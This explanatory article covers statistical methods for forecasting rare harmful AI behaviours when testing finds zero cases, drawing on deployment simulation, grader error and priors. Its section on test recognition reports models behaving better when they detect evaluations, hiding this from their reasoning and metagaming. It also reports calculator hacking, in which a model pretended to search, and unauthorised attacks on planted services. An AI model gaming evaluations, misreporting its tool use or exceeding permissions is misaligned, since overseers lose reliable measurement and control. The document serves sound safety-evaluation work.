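# Forecasting how often a rare harmful AI behaviour will occur when no cases have been observed

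## What is being forecast, and why a count of zero is a problem

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff and outside evaluators try to estimate how often it will misbehave once people use it. They usually estimate a rate for each kind of misbehaviour, such as how many responses in every 100,000 will contain harassment or how many will contain unsafe help with self-harm. For the common kinds, this resembles any other forecasting from past data, because there are cases from earlier models to count. For some rare and serious kinds, testers graded the earlier models' responses and found no cases, but the forecaster still has to name a rate for the next model.

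Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which began publishing such forecasts in 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method and compares its forecasts with later behaviour for models in the GPT-5 series, most carefully for GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. One of the paper's categories, extremism, shows why a count of zero is a problem. A test made of difficult prompts recorded no extremist output from any of the models, but graders found such output in real use.

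### The quantity and the model behind it

The quantity to forecast is prevalence, the share of a model's responses in real use that fall into a given category of misbehaviour. Each response counts as one assistant turn, so a conversation in which the user sends five messages normally contains five turns. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which is a prevalence of about 47 violations per 100,000 turns. This estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects its other safeguards to make the rate in actual use lower.

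A category is a defined type of misbehaviour with its own grading instructions. Williams and colleagues track twenty, of which eleven concern disallowed content and nine concern conduct such as lying about the output of a tool. Their extremism category covers praise, propaganda, recruitment and assistance for extremist causes. The boundaries of categories are conventions, and they change. OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests into one in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so "hate" scores from before and after the merger measure different things.

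The grader is the person or, at this scale, the model that applies the label. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each category, to label only the last assistant turn of each conversation. Every published rate therefore measures how often the grader applied a label, and OpenAI cautions that its labels may be less precise where the behaviour is rare.

The statistical model is the one for tossing a biased coin. An evaluator grades N turns and finds K cases. Each turn counts as an independent trial with the same unknown probability θ of being a case, and θ is the prevalence. The probability of finding exactly k cases is then binomial:

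P(K = k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(N − k)

For k = 0 almost everything drops out:

P(K = 0) = (1 − θ)^N ≈ e^(−Nθ)

Nθ is the expected number of cases, and the chance of seeing none falls exponentially as Nθ grows. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) graded about 100,000 responses per model in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, so a single case corresponds to a rate of 1 per 100,000. A behaviour with a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 has a 5% chance of not appearing at all in a sample of that size.

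The binomial model assumes that turns are independent and that the rate is constant, and neither assumption holds exactly. One user who spends an evening trying to extract propaganda produces a cluster of related turns. The rate also drifts. Williams and colleagues tracked their categories weekly and found that rates typically varied more within one model's life than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt and other adjustments complicate that comparison. It is safer to read θ as an average over a stated population of turns and a stated period. For GPT-5.4, the period ran from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release, and N was about 700,000.

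### Two sources of evidence before release

The new model has not yet been in real use when the forecast is made. Evaluators have two main substitutes for data from real use. OpenAI draws both from its users' past conversations but selects the conversations differently for each.

In deployment simulation, the evaluator samples user messages uniformly from recent traffic of the model now in service. The evaluator keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest, including the old model's reply. The unreleased model then writes a new reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet defined, and the evaluator adds any that matter to the list of categories, then freezes the grading instructions. The graders label the new replies, and the share in each category becomes the forecast. Once the model is in public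 use, the evaluator runs the same graders over a sample of its real traffic and compares the observed rate in each category with the forecast.

The sample represents only the traffic that OpenAI makes eligible. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models, temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with file attachments. They also regenerate only a single reply, so the simulation does not capture how a user would have responded to the new model or what might have followed. In preliminary trials, however, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates. Within those limits, the result is a direct estimate of prevalence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

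The other substitute is a test that OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts. It also uses real conversations, but OpenAI chose them because earlier models had handled them badly. The score is the share of new responses that are not unsafe, so the failure rate is one minus the score. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.4 card that these error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The table shows the size of the gap for GPT-5.4, using figures from Williams and colleagues, and its last column adds the ratio between the two rates.

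| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Cases per 100,000 turns in real use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

If the ratio were the same everywhere, a forecaster could divide by it and have a prevalence. It varies twentyfold among the categories with any failures. A little algebra explains why. Let s be the share of real traffic that resembles the hard prompts, f the model's failure rate on that share, and g its failure rate on all the rest. Then

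prevalence = s × f + (1 − s) × g

and the hard-prompt test measures only f. For harassment, f is 21%. If every real case came from conversations like those in the test, such conversations would have to make up about 0.3% of traffic, but nothing in the test can confirm that figure, and g may well not be zero.

The failure rate on hard prompts can also move in the opposite direction to the rate in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the violent-wrongdoing prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Hard prompts are still useful because, unlike simulation, they test a model on severe situations that a uniform sample would hardly ever contain.

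### A zero in a test, in simulation and in real use

"No cases observed" can describe three different situations, and the forecaster's position differs a good deal between them.

A zero on hard prompts is the weakest evidence. In the equation above, it suggests that f is small but gives no information about g. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the non-violent wrongdoing prompts but still produced 11.4 cases per 100,000 turns in real use. For extremism, the test recorded no failures for four successive models, but GPT-5.4 produced 4.6 cases per 100,000 turns in real use. A test built from past failures can yield none because the bad responses that got a prompt included could have come from older models, or could have been poor but not unsafe.

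These tests can also be small. Three models scored 1.000 on the extremism test, meaning no failures, before OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported 0.925 for the next model. The flagship version of GPT-5.6 later scored 0.962. Those scores match 4 and 2 failures among 53 prompts, though the number of prompts could also be a multiple of 53. If there are only 53, a model that fails on one such prompt in fifty has about a one-in-three chance of a perfect score.

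Other targeted tests have the same weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard hacking exercises in which the company planted services that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked them, whereas its predecessor did in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI adds that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

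When the only zero is on hard prompts, though, the forecaster usually has better evidence. Graders have sampled traffic from earlier deployed models, and those counts may well be positive, as they were for extremism. Simulated counts for the new model are often available too. The forecaster then has to decide how much weight to give a handful of real cases.

A count of zero in simulated use is direct evidence about prevalence, because the sample stands in for ordinary traffic. This evidence is limited mainly by the sample's size and by how closely the simulation matches real conditions. For Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work and graded the final turn of each for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Neither Astra nor its predecessor received a flag at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If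 the true rate had been one in 54,218, each model would still have had a 37% chance of receiving no such flags. The forecaster can add the earlier model's record in real use, which often comes from a larger sample, and any failures on hard prompts, which at least show that the behaviour is possible.

In the level-4 case that record was empty as well. According to OpenAI, only false positives and synthetic cases made to check the monitor had ever triggered the level. This is a zero in real use, which is the most informative of the three about ordinary traffic but leaves a forecaster with the least to work from. No earlier model supplies a rate, and a simulation of the next model will probably also produce a zero because it starts from the same conversations. The forecaster still has hard prompts, deliberate attacks by testers and constructed scenarios, all of which can produce failures but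 don't show how often the triggering situation arises. However long the model has been in service, a zero in real use supports no rate at all unless the number of graded turns is known.

### Why zero divided by N is not a forecast

The obvious estimate of a behaviour's rate is K/N, the number of cases observed divided by the number of responses sampled. It works well for common behaviours. But when K = 0, the estimate is zero whatever the sample size, so 53 clean responses give the same estimate as 700,000, even though the larger sample is far stronger evidence that the behaviour is rare.

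Taken as a forecast, that number is a claim that the behaviour cannot happen. A finite sample can't support such a claim, and a single later case refutes it. The trouble reaches the scoring as well. Williams and colleagues compare forecasts by negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the observed count becomes less probable under the forecast rate p:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

The logarithm of zero does not exist, and as p approaches zero the penalty for even one observed case grows without limit. If the forecast for one of twenty categories were zero and one case then appeared in 700,000 turns, the average penalty would be infinite, however accurate the other nineteen forecasts were. Zeros also cause a problem before scoring. To predict production rates from hard-prompt results, the same researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of both rates for earlier models,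 but for extremism all three earlier hard-prompt rates were zero and so had no logarithms.

A count of zero also makes ratios unusable. Developers care mostly about multiples, since a rise from 1 to 10 per 100,000 means ten times as many incidents, so Williams and colleagues measure both forecast errors and changes between models as factors. The difference between zero and 4.6 cannot be expressed as a factor. If two models both score zero, their ratio is undefined, and comparing them cannot show which is likely to be worse. The researchers avoid these problems by adding half a case to every count, which is called Jeffreys smoothing.

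A behaviour too rare to show up in testing can still matter in use, because a deployed model may run for far more turns than an evaluator can test. The expected number of cases is the rate multiplied by the number of turns, so a behaviour that occurs once per million turns will occur about 1,000 times in a billion. If an evaluator simulates 200,000 turns before release, the expected number of cases in that sample is only 0.2, and the chance of seeing none is 82%.

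OpenAI acknowledges such a floor, saying that in its experiments the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 5,000 times in a billion turns. Larger samples lower the floor only in proportion to their size. For example, a failure that occurs once in ten million turns has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of a million turns, but would occur about 100 times in a billion.

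## Checking what the zero count could have missed

A count of zero puts an upper limit on the true rate only if the sample could have included cases and the grader would have labelled them. If either condition fails, a larger sample does not help. For example, a grader that cannot recognise extremist propaganda will find none even in a million turns. Evaluators can test most of these conditions before they calculate anything, and some of the tests take very little effort.

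### Missed cases and false alarms

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real cases that it labels as cases. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless turns to which it wrongly applies the label. If the true prevalence is θ, the grader flags turns at the rate

flagged rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose it flags nothing in N turns. By the usual rule for zero counts, the flagged rate is then below about 3/N at 95% confidence. False alarms can only add to the flagged rate, so s × θ must lie below 3/N as well, which gives

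θ < 3 / (s × N)

If no cases are found in 100,000 turns, a perfect grader gives a bound of 3 per 100,000. A grader that misses half the cases doubles the bound to 6, and one that catches a fifth of them raises it to 15.

The zero itself gives no information about s. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme example from a company whose chat agent takes food and drink orders. The company's automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that graded them noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate used neither its notes nor its scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The preprint covers machine-generated conversations at one company, so its percentages may not apply to other systems,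 but it shows that a fault between the grader and the final count can produce a zero.

Evaluators can check for such faults by planting known cases in the sample and counting how many the pipeline reports. OpenAI's synthetic cases for the highest level of its misalignment monitor served a similar purpose. If evaluators plant 20 cases and the pipeline reports them all, s is at least 0.86 at 95% confidence, and the bound on θ rises by at most about 16%.

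The planted cases have to resemble what the new model would write, since a grader that catches blatant propaganda may miss a subtler version. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medical tests, whose error rates must carry over from the validation study to the main one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that evaluators who calibrate a grader once and reuse the result for several models assume the grader behaves the same way on all of them.

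Sensitivity also depends on what the grader can see. Zhang and colleagues found that the defects hardest to catch automatically were spread over several turns, such as an order that no longer matched what the customer had agreed to. For some misconduct, the evidence is in the model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error of their forecasts rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned conduct, but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

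False alarms cannot explain a zero, but they do inflate the small positive counts that a forecaster takes from earlier models. If a category's true rate is 1 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless turn in 100,000, the measured rate is about twice the true one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in estimating how much of what Pinterest users view breaks the rules. Missed cases can lower an estimate by no more than the share missed, whereas false alarms can multiply it many times over when the category is rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector separated attacks from other sessions fairly well, but if only one session in 1,000 were an attack, just 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

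People would have to check about 300,000 harmless turns and find no false alarms to show that f is below 1 in 100,000. Reading every flagged turn takes far less work, because a rare category produces so few flags. At 5 flags per 100,000 turns, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain 35 to read.

An evaluator who knows s and f can also correct the flagged rate, p, with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It is the equation for the flagged rate solved for θ:

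θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts the correction to graders that are language models. The correction works well for common behaviours but badly when the true rate is near zero. For example, if the grader flags 2 turns per 100,000, with s = 0.8 and f = 1 per 100,000, the corrected rate is 1.25 per 100,000. If f is really 2.5 per 100,000, the formula gives about −0.6 per 100,000, which is impossible. A validation set of ordinary size is too small to distinguish those two values of f.

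Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with much larger rates. In a survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating f from only 32 people.

If p is zero, the corrected rate is always zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true rate can't be estimated from a gate that never flags anything without independent human data. That is true of the formula, but the bound 3/(sN) still holds if planted cases have established a minimum value for s. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only once the false-alarm rate f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a category at 1 per 100,000, that would be one false alarm in a million turns, which is too rare to measure in practice. In that case, it is better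 to read the flagged turns.

### Whether the sample invites the behaviour

A model might write recruitment material for any extremist group on request and still show no cases in a sample where nobody asks for it. The relevant sample size is the number of turns that gave the model an occasion to misbehave, which can be a tiny part of N.

Suppose such requests make up 1 in 1,000 turns in real use but only 1 in 10,000 in the sample. A sample of 100,000 turns then contains about ten. If the model handles all ten safely, its failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In real use that would mean up to 26 cases per 100,000 turns, whereas the bound calculated from all 100,000 sampled turns is 3. To catch this, evaluators can search the users' messages for the relevant kind of request, ignoring the model's replies, and compare the count with the same search in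 real traffic. If the search finds only a handful in the sample, the zero count is weak evidence about that category.

The problem is worst for outside researchers, who cannot see a developer's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll tested how well public conversations can substitute for that traffic. They used WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations at random and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A grader labelled the replies in 19 categories, and they compared the results with rates in real use. A behaviour rarer than about 3 per 100,000 could easily not appear in a sample of that size.

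The old conversations gave better forecasts than one might expect, with about 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the three models that Williams and colleagues compared, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations.

Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps, than in the others. These six include lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work is complete. The figure is a raw average, and a few very large errors probably account for much of it, since the mean error over all misalignment categories was only 3.6. The shortness of the sampled conversations can explain why the agentic categories did worse. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained two user turns or fewer, and 3%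 consisted of a single greeting. A model has little opportunity to lie about a tool's output in such conversations, so finding no cases in WildChat would be weak evidence that the behaviour is rare.

The two researchers acknowledge that people who agree to publish their chats may also avoid sensitive subjects. OpenAI's own samples have a similar gap because they leave out temporary chats and users who opted out. Someone seeking extremist material could plausibly prefer those settings, and a search of the eligible conversations cannot show how many people do this.

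### Recognising a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. If the awareness suppresses bad behaviour, a count of zero shows only how the model acts when it thinks it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues measured how much tests differ in appearance from real use. GPT-5.2 produced the responses in real conversations, in simulated deployment and in a set of traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from an evaluation. Other monitors searched the responding model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

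| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector judges the transcript to be an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

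The scheming tests check whether a model covertly pursues its own aims, and the reward-hacking tests check whether it games a score. If a model misbehaved only when it thought a situation was real, and recognised tests as reliably as the detector did, it could misbehave in only about one of the roughly 10,000 scheming scenarios. This is a worst case, because the researchers asked the detector directly whether it was looking at a test, whereas a model working on a task may never consider the question. The detector also relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions, which evaluators can remove.

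The gap between real use and simulation is much smaller, with all three simulated rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. A zero count in deployment simulation is therefore much less exposed to this problem than a zero count in a constructed scenario. The collection did not include Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations and may look less artificial than the other tests.

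There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of the evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. Evaluators can check a zero count in the same way, by removing the cues or suppressing the awareness inside the model and running the scenarios again. If cases appear, the original zero depended on the model recognising the test.

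Searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test is a weaker check. The LessWrong forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos model found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning. A model that rarely mentions being tested may therefore still be behaving differently in tests.

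### Many turns from few users

Ten turns from the same user, or from slight variations of one template, may all succeed or fail together and so provide little more information than one turn.

The usual correction replaces N with an effective sample size. If each user contributes m turns and the correlation between turns from one user is ρ, then

effective N = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Suppose a sample contains 100,000 turns, ten from each of 10,000 users. If ρ is 0.2, the effective sample is about 35,700 turns, and a zero count gives an upper bound of 8.4 per 100,000 turns, instead of the 3 per 100,000 it would give if the turns were independent. If turns from the same user always have the same outcome, ρ is 1, the effective sample is 10,000 turns, and the bound is 30 per 100,000.

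Clustering also makes a zero count more likely than the ordinary formula gives. Suppose the expected number of cases in the sample is three. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is 5%. If they come in bursts of ten, each from a single user, the expected number of bursts is 0.3 and the chance of seeing none rises to 74%.

When a category has no observed cases, ρ cannot be estimated from that category's data. An evaluator can instead use an estimate from a more common category, such as harassment, by checking how often several cases come from the same user. A more cautious option is to set ρ to 1 and count users or templates instead of turns. If that count is much smaller than N, the zero count may be much weaker evidence than it would be from N independent turns.

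Dependence between samples is probably not a serious problem for OpenAI's samples of ChatGPT traffic. The GPT-5.4 sample had about 700,000 conversations and roughly as many graded turns, which means few turns can have come from the same conversation. The risk is greater for samples from a small population. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees to test tool simulation, and many of those sessions must have come from the same people working on the same code. Constructed tests can be worse still, because an evaluator can generate thousands of prompts from a dozen templates.

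Unequal weights shrink a sample too. When evaluators deliberately oversample risky material and then reweight it, they can calculate the effective size with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, in which a is the weight of each item:

effective N = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

The effective size equals N when all the weights are equal. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, strong oversampling reduced the effective size of a sample of 10,000 labelled items to about 800, although the sample contained more violations.

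### Types of misbehaviour that no grader looks for

All of these checks assume that somebody has already defined the type of misbehaviour being counted. A new type has no grader, so its recorded count is zero however common it is. OpenAI relies on an automated audit to find new types. Before examining GPT-5.4's real traffic, the company's researchers calculated how common a new type would have to be for the audit to find it.

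They assumed that the audit would miss a type only if fewer than ten of its cases appeared in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most ten new types, and they wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold. Dividing 5% by ten allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one.

If a type has a true rate θ, its expected number of cases is λ = Nθ. The chance of seeing fewer than ten is approximately

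P(K < 10) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

The probability that a type occurs fewer than ten times falls to 0.5% when its expected count, λ, is about 20. At that count, the audit is nearly certain to have at least ten cases to find. With N at about 700,000 turns, the threshold is 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000 turns. Williams and colleagues found no new type when they audited GPT-5.4's real traffic, which supports their prediction that none existed above that rate. For a simulation of 200,000 turns before release, the threshold would be 10 per 100,000.

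The result depends little on the limit of ten new types. If the limit were a hundred, the permitted chance of missing each type would fall to 0.05%, the required number of expected cases would rise from 20 to about 24, and the threshold would become 3.4 per 100,000.

The assumption that the audit detects every type of behaviour with at least ten cases matters far more, because the audit has to find ten turns among 700,000 and group them together. If it needed thirty cases to do this, the threshold would be 6.6 per 100,000. If it detected each such type only 90% of the time, and ten new types existed close to the threshold, it would miss at least one of them about two times in three. If the audit could not recognise the behaviour at all, more data would not help.

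The assumption of perfect recall may be wrong. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of hidden intentions, meaning manipulative aims that a response does not disclose. Judges that had not been told which category to look for often missed many real cases, and when cases were rare, most of their alerts were false. The paper's detailed results for rare cases come from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so current judges may do better. OpenAI's evidence for its audit comes from a single behaviour, calculator hacking, which the researchers describe as relatively prevalent. Planting ten cases each of several invented types of misbehaviour would test the assumption directly.

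The threshold also applies to each type separately. A hundred unknown types could each occur once per 100,000 turns and stay below it, while together they would affect 100 turns in every 100,000. Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses this combined probability. It estimates the chance that the next observation will belong to a type not yet seen:

chance of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

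If an audit of 700,000 turns finds three types of failure once each, the estimated combined rate of all unseen types is 3/700,000, or about 0.4 per 100,000 turns. The estimate uses types seen exactly once because each would have remained unseen until the final turn if its only case had come last.

Good-Turing is hard to apply to rare failures because auditors must notice types that appear only once, which is harder than noticing types with ten cases. If they find no such types, the estimate is zero, which leaves the forecaster with the original problem. The estimate also depends on how people group the failures. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to other material, notes that leaving paraphrases separate increases the number of items seen once and so raises the estimate. Conversely, merging distinct failures would hide new types.

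The general error guarantee is also too loose to help. With 700,000 observations, the version that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes puts the true value within about 0.6 percentage points of the estimate at 95% confidence. That margin is about 600 per 100,000, or about 200 times OpenAI's threshold. The actual error may be much smaller, because the guarantee has to cover every possible distribution.

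Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound for this setting that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every turn and stops when the result looks good. Their method resembles a series of bets against the claim that a new type of failure will appear with probability u or more. After each turn, the bettor's stake changes by the factor

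1 + λ × (u − x)

where λ here is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1, and x is 1 if the turn revealed a new type and 0 otherwise. If the claim is true, the stake cannot grow on average. A twentyfold gain is therefore evidence against the claim at the 95% level. The researchers combine bets of different sizes and starting times, because the chance of a new type falls as testers discover more of them.

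On records of real coding agents, this method gave tighter bounds than simple versions based on Good-Turing. Even if n turns reveal no new type of failure, the bound cannot fall below about 3/n, which is 0.4 per 100,000 for 700,000 turns. The method also requires independent draws and a reliable way to recognise new failures, although the researchers offer extensions for a different mix of tasks and for imperfect automatic labels.

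### Calculator hacking

One new type of failure, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, did appear during the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. Sheahan and Carroll also reproduced it, at a rate similar to the real one, using WildChat conversations from more than a year before GPT-5.1 existed. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new failure if they contain the right kind of request.

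Even after OpenAI had defined the category, the simulation predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, while the rate in real use was 35.2. This error, a factor of about 21, was the largest among the twenty categories. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been much closer.

The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own past conversations, so the model and prompts matched real use and only the environment was simulated. The simulated environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the simulation's sampling pipeline, which differed from the product's and which they have since changed.

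Evaluators can run the same comparison before a release by simulating the model already in use and checking the result against its known rates. If the simulation produces far fewer cases in a category than real use did, finding no simulated cases in that category is weak evidence that the behaviour is rare. If the simulation underestimates a behaviour by as much as it did calculator hacking, a true rate of one case per 100,000 turns would appear as about 0.05 per 100,000, and a simulation of 100,000 turns would contain no cases 95% of the time.

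## Turning a zero count into a rate and an upper bound

After checking the grader and the sample, a forecaster can calculate two useful numbers from a zero count: an upper bound on the rate and a best estimate of it. Suppose an evaluator grades 200,000 independent turns with a reliable grader and finds no cases of some behaviour. (OpenAI's samples of real use for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were each about that size.) The usual upper bound is 1.5 cases per 100,000 turns, which depends only on the data and the chosen confidence level. The best estimate is harder to settle, because standard methods give values from 0 to 0.5 per 100,000 and the data can't show which is right.

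### The exact bound and the rule of three

The confidence interval taught in introductory courses fails for a zero count. It starts from the observed rate, p = K/N, and extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / N]

This formula uses a normal approximation, which treats the count as if it followed a symmetric bell curve. It also estimates how much counts vary between samples by using the observed rate in place of the unknown true one. When K = 0, the estimated variation is zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero whether the evaluator graded 20 turns or 200,000.

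The exact method instead uses the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − θ)^N. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − θ)^N = 0.05

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For zero cases in 200,000 turns, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1.498 per 100,000 turns. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time.

A short approximation makes the formula easy to use. Taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so

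θ ≈ 3/N

This is the rule of three, and for 200,000 turns it gives 1.5 per 100,000. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand introduced it to many medical readers in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from that article about contrast agents, which are substances given to patients before a scan. An established agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had the reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, so the absence of reactions was compatible with a rate twelve times that of the established one.

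Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. They limited it to samples of more than 30, because the approximation is less accurate for small ones. In a letter in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne found that 3/N overstates the exact bound by 7.8% for 20 trials and by about 2% for 80. The error is negligible for simulated traffic and small even for a test of 53 hard prompts, where the rule gives 5.7% and the exact formula gives 5.5%.

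Using the wrong confidence level causes larger errors. Browne gave the exact formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/N), and Winkler corrected it in his reply. Browne's version gives the rate at which a zero count has a 95% chance of occurring. For 200,000 turns, that rate is 0.026 per 100,000, which is 58 times too low.

Statistical software can produce a smaller discrepancy in the other direction. A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, the lower limit is zero and the true rate cannot fall below it, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. For 200,000 turns, the upper limit of this interval is 1.84 per 100,000. Two evaluators with the same data can therefore publish different "95%" bounds, and readers won't know why unless the evaluators state which kind they used.

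The 95% means that if evaluators always calculate the bound this way, at most 5% of their bounds will fall below the true rate. It does not mean that the rate in this case has a 95% probability of being under 1.5 per 100,000, because that probability also depends on how plausible the different rates were before testing.

Eddings proposed a way to report the evidence without either interpretation. The likelihood of a rate is the probability of the observed data at that rate. With no cases, the best-fitting rate is zero, which has a likelihood of 1. A 1/k support interval contains every rate whose likelihood is at least 1/k of the maximum, and its upper end is 1 − k^(−1/N). Setting k to 20 reproduces the exact 95% bound. The more usual choices of 8 and 32 give upper ends of 1.04 and 1.73 per 100,000 in this example.

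### How the prior determines the estimate

To get a best estimate above zero, a forecaster can use Bayesian statistics. This requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates that the forecaster states before counting the cases. The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

The prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen a cases in a + b turns. To update it, the forecaster multiplies it by the probability of the data, which for no cases in N turns is (1 − θ)^N. The exponents of (1 − θ) add together, so the result is another beta distribution, Beta(a, b + N). This is the posterior, and its mean is

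estimated rate = a / (a + b + N)

The uniform (or Bayes-Laplace) prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely and gives an estimate of 1/200,002, or 0.5 per 100,000. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 100% and gives 0.5/200,001, or 0.25 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys prior because it adds half as much invented data as the uniform prior.

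Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes another prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3), which he calls neutral. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), adds no invented data. Its estimate is always K/N, so a zero count again gives an estimate of zero, and the posterior is not a valid probability distribution. The table gives the results for the other three priors after no cases in 200,000 turns.

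| Prior | Value of a and b | Mean, per 100,000 | Median, per 100,000 | 95% upper bound, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.50 |

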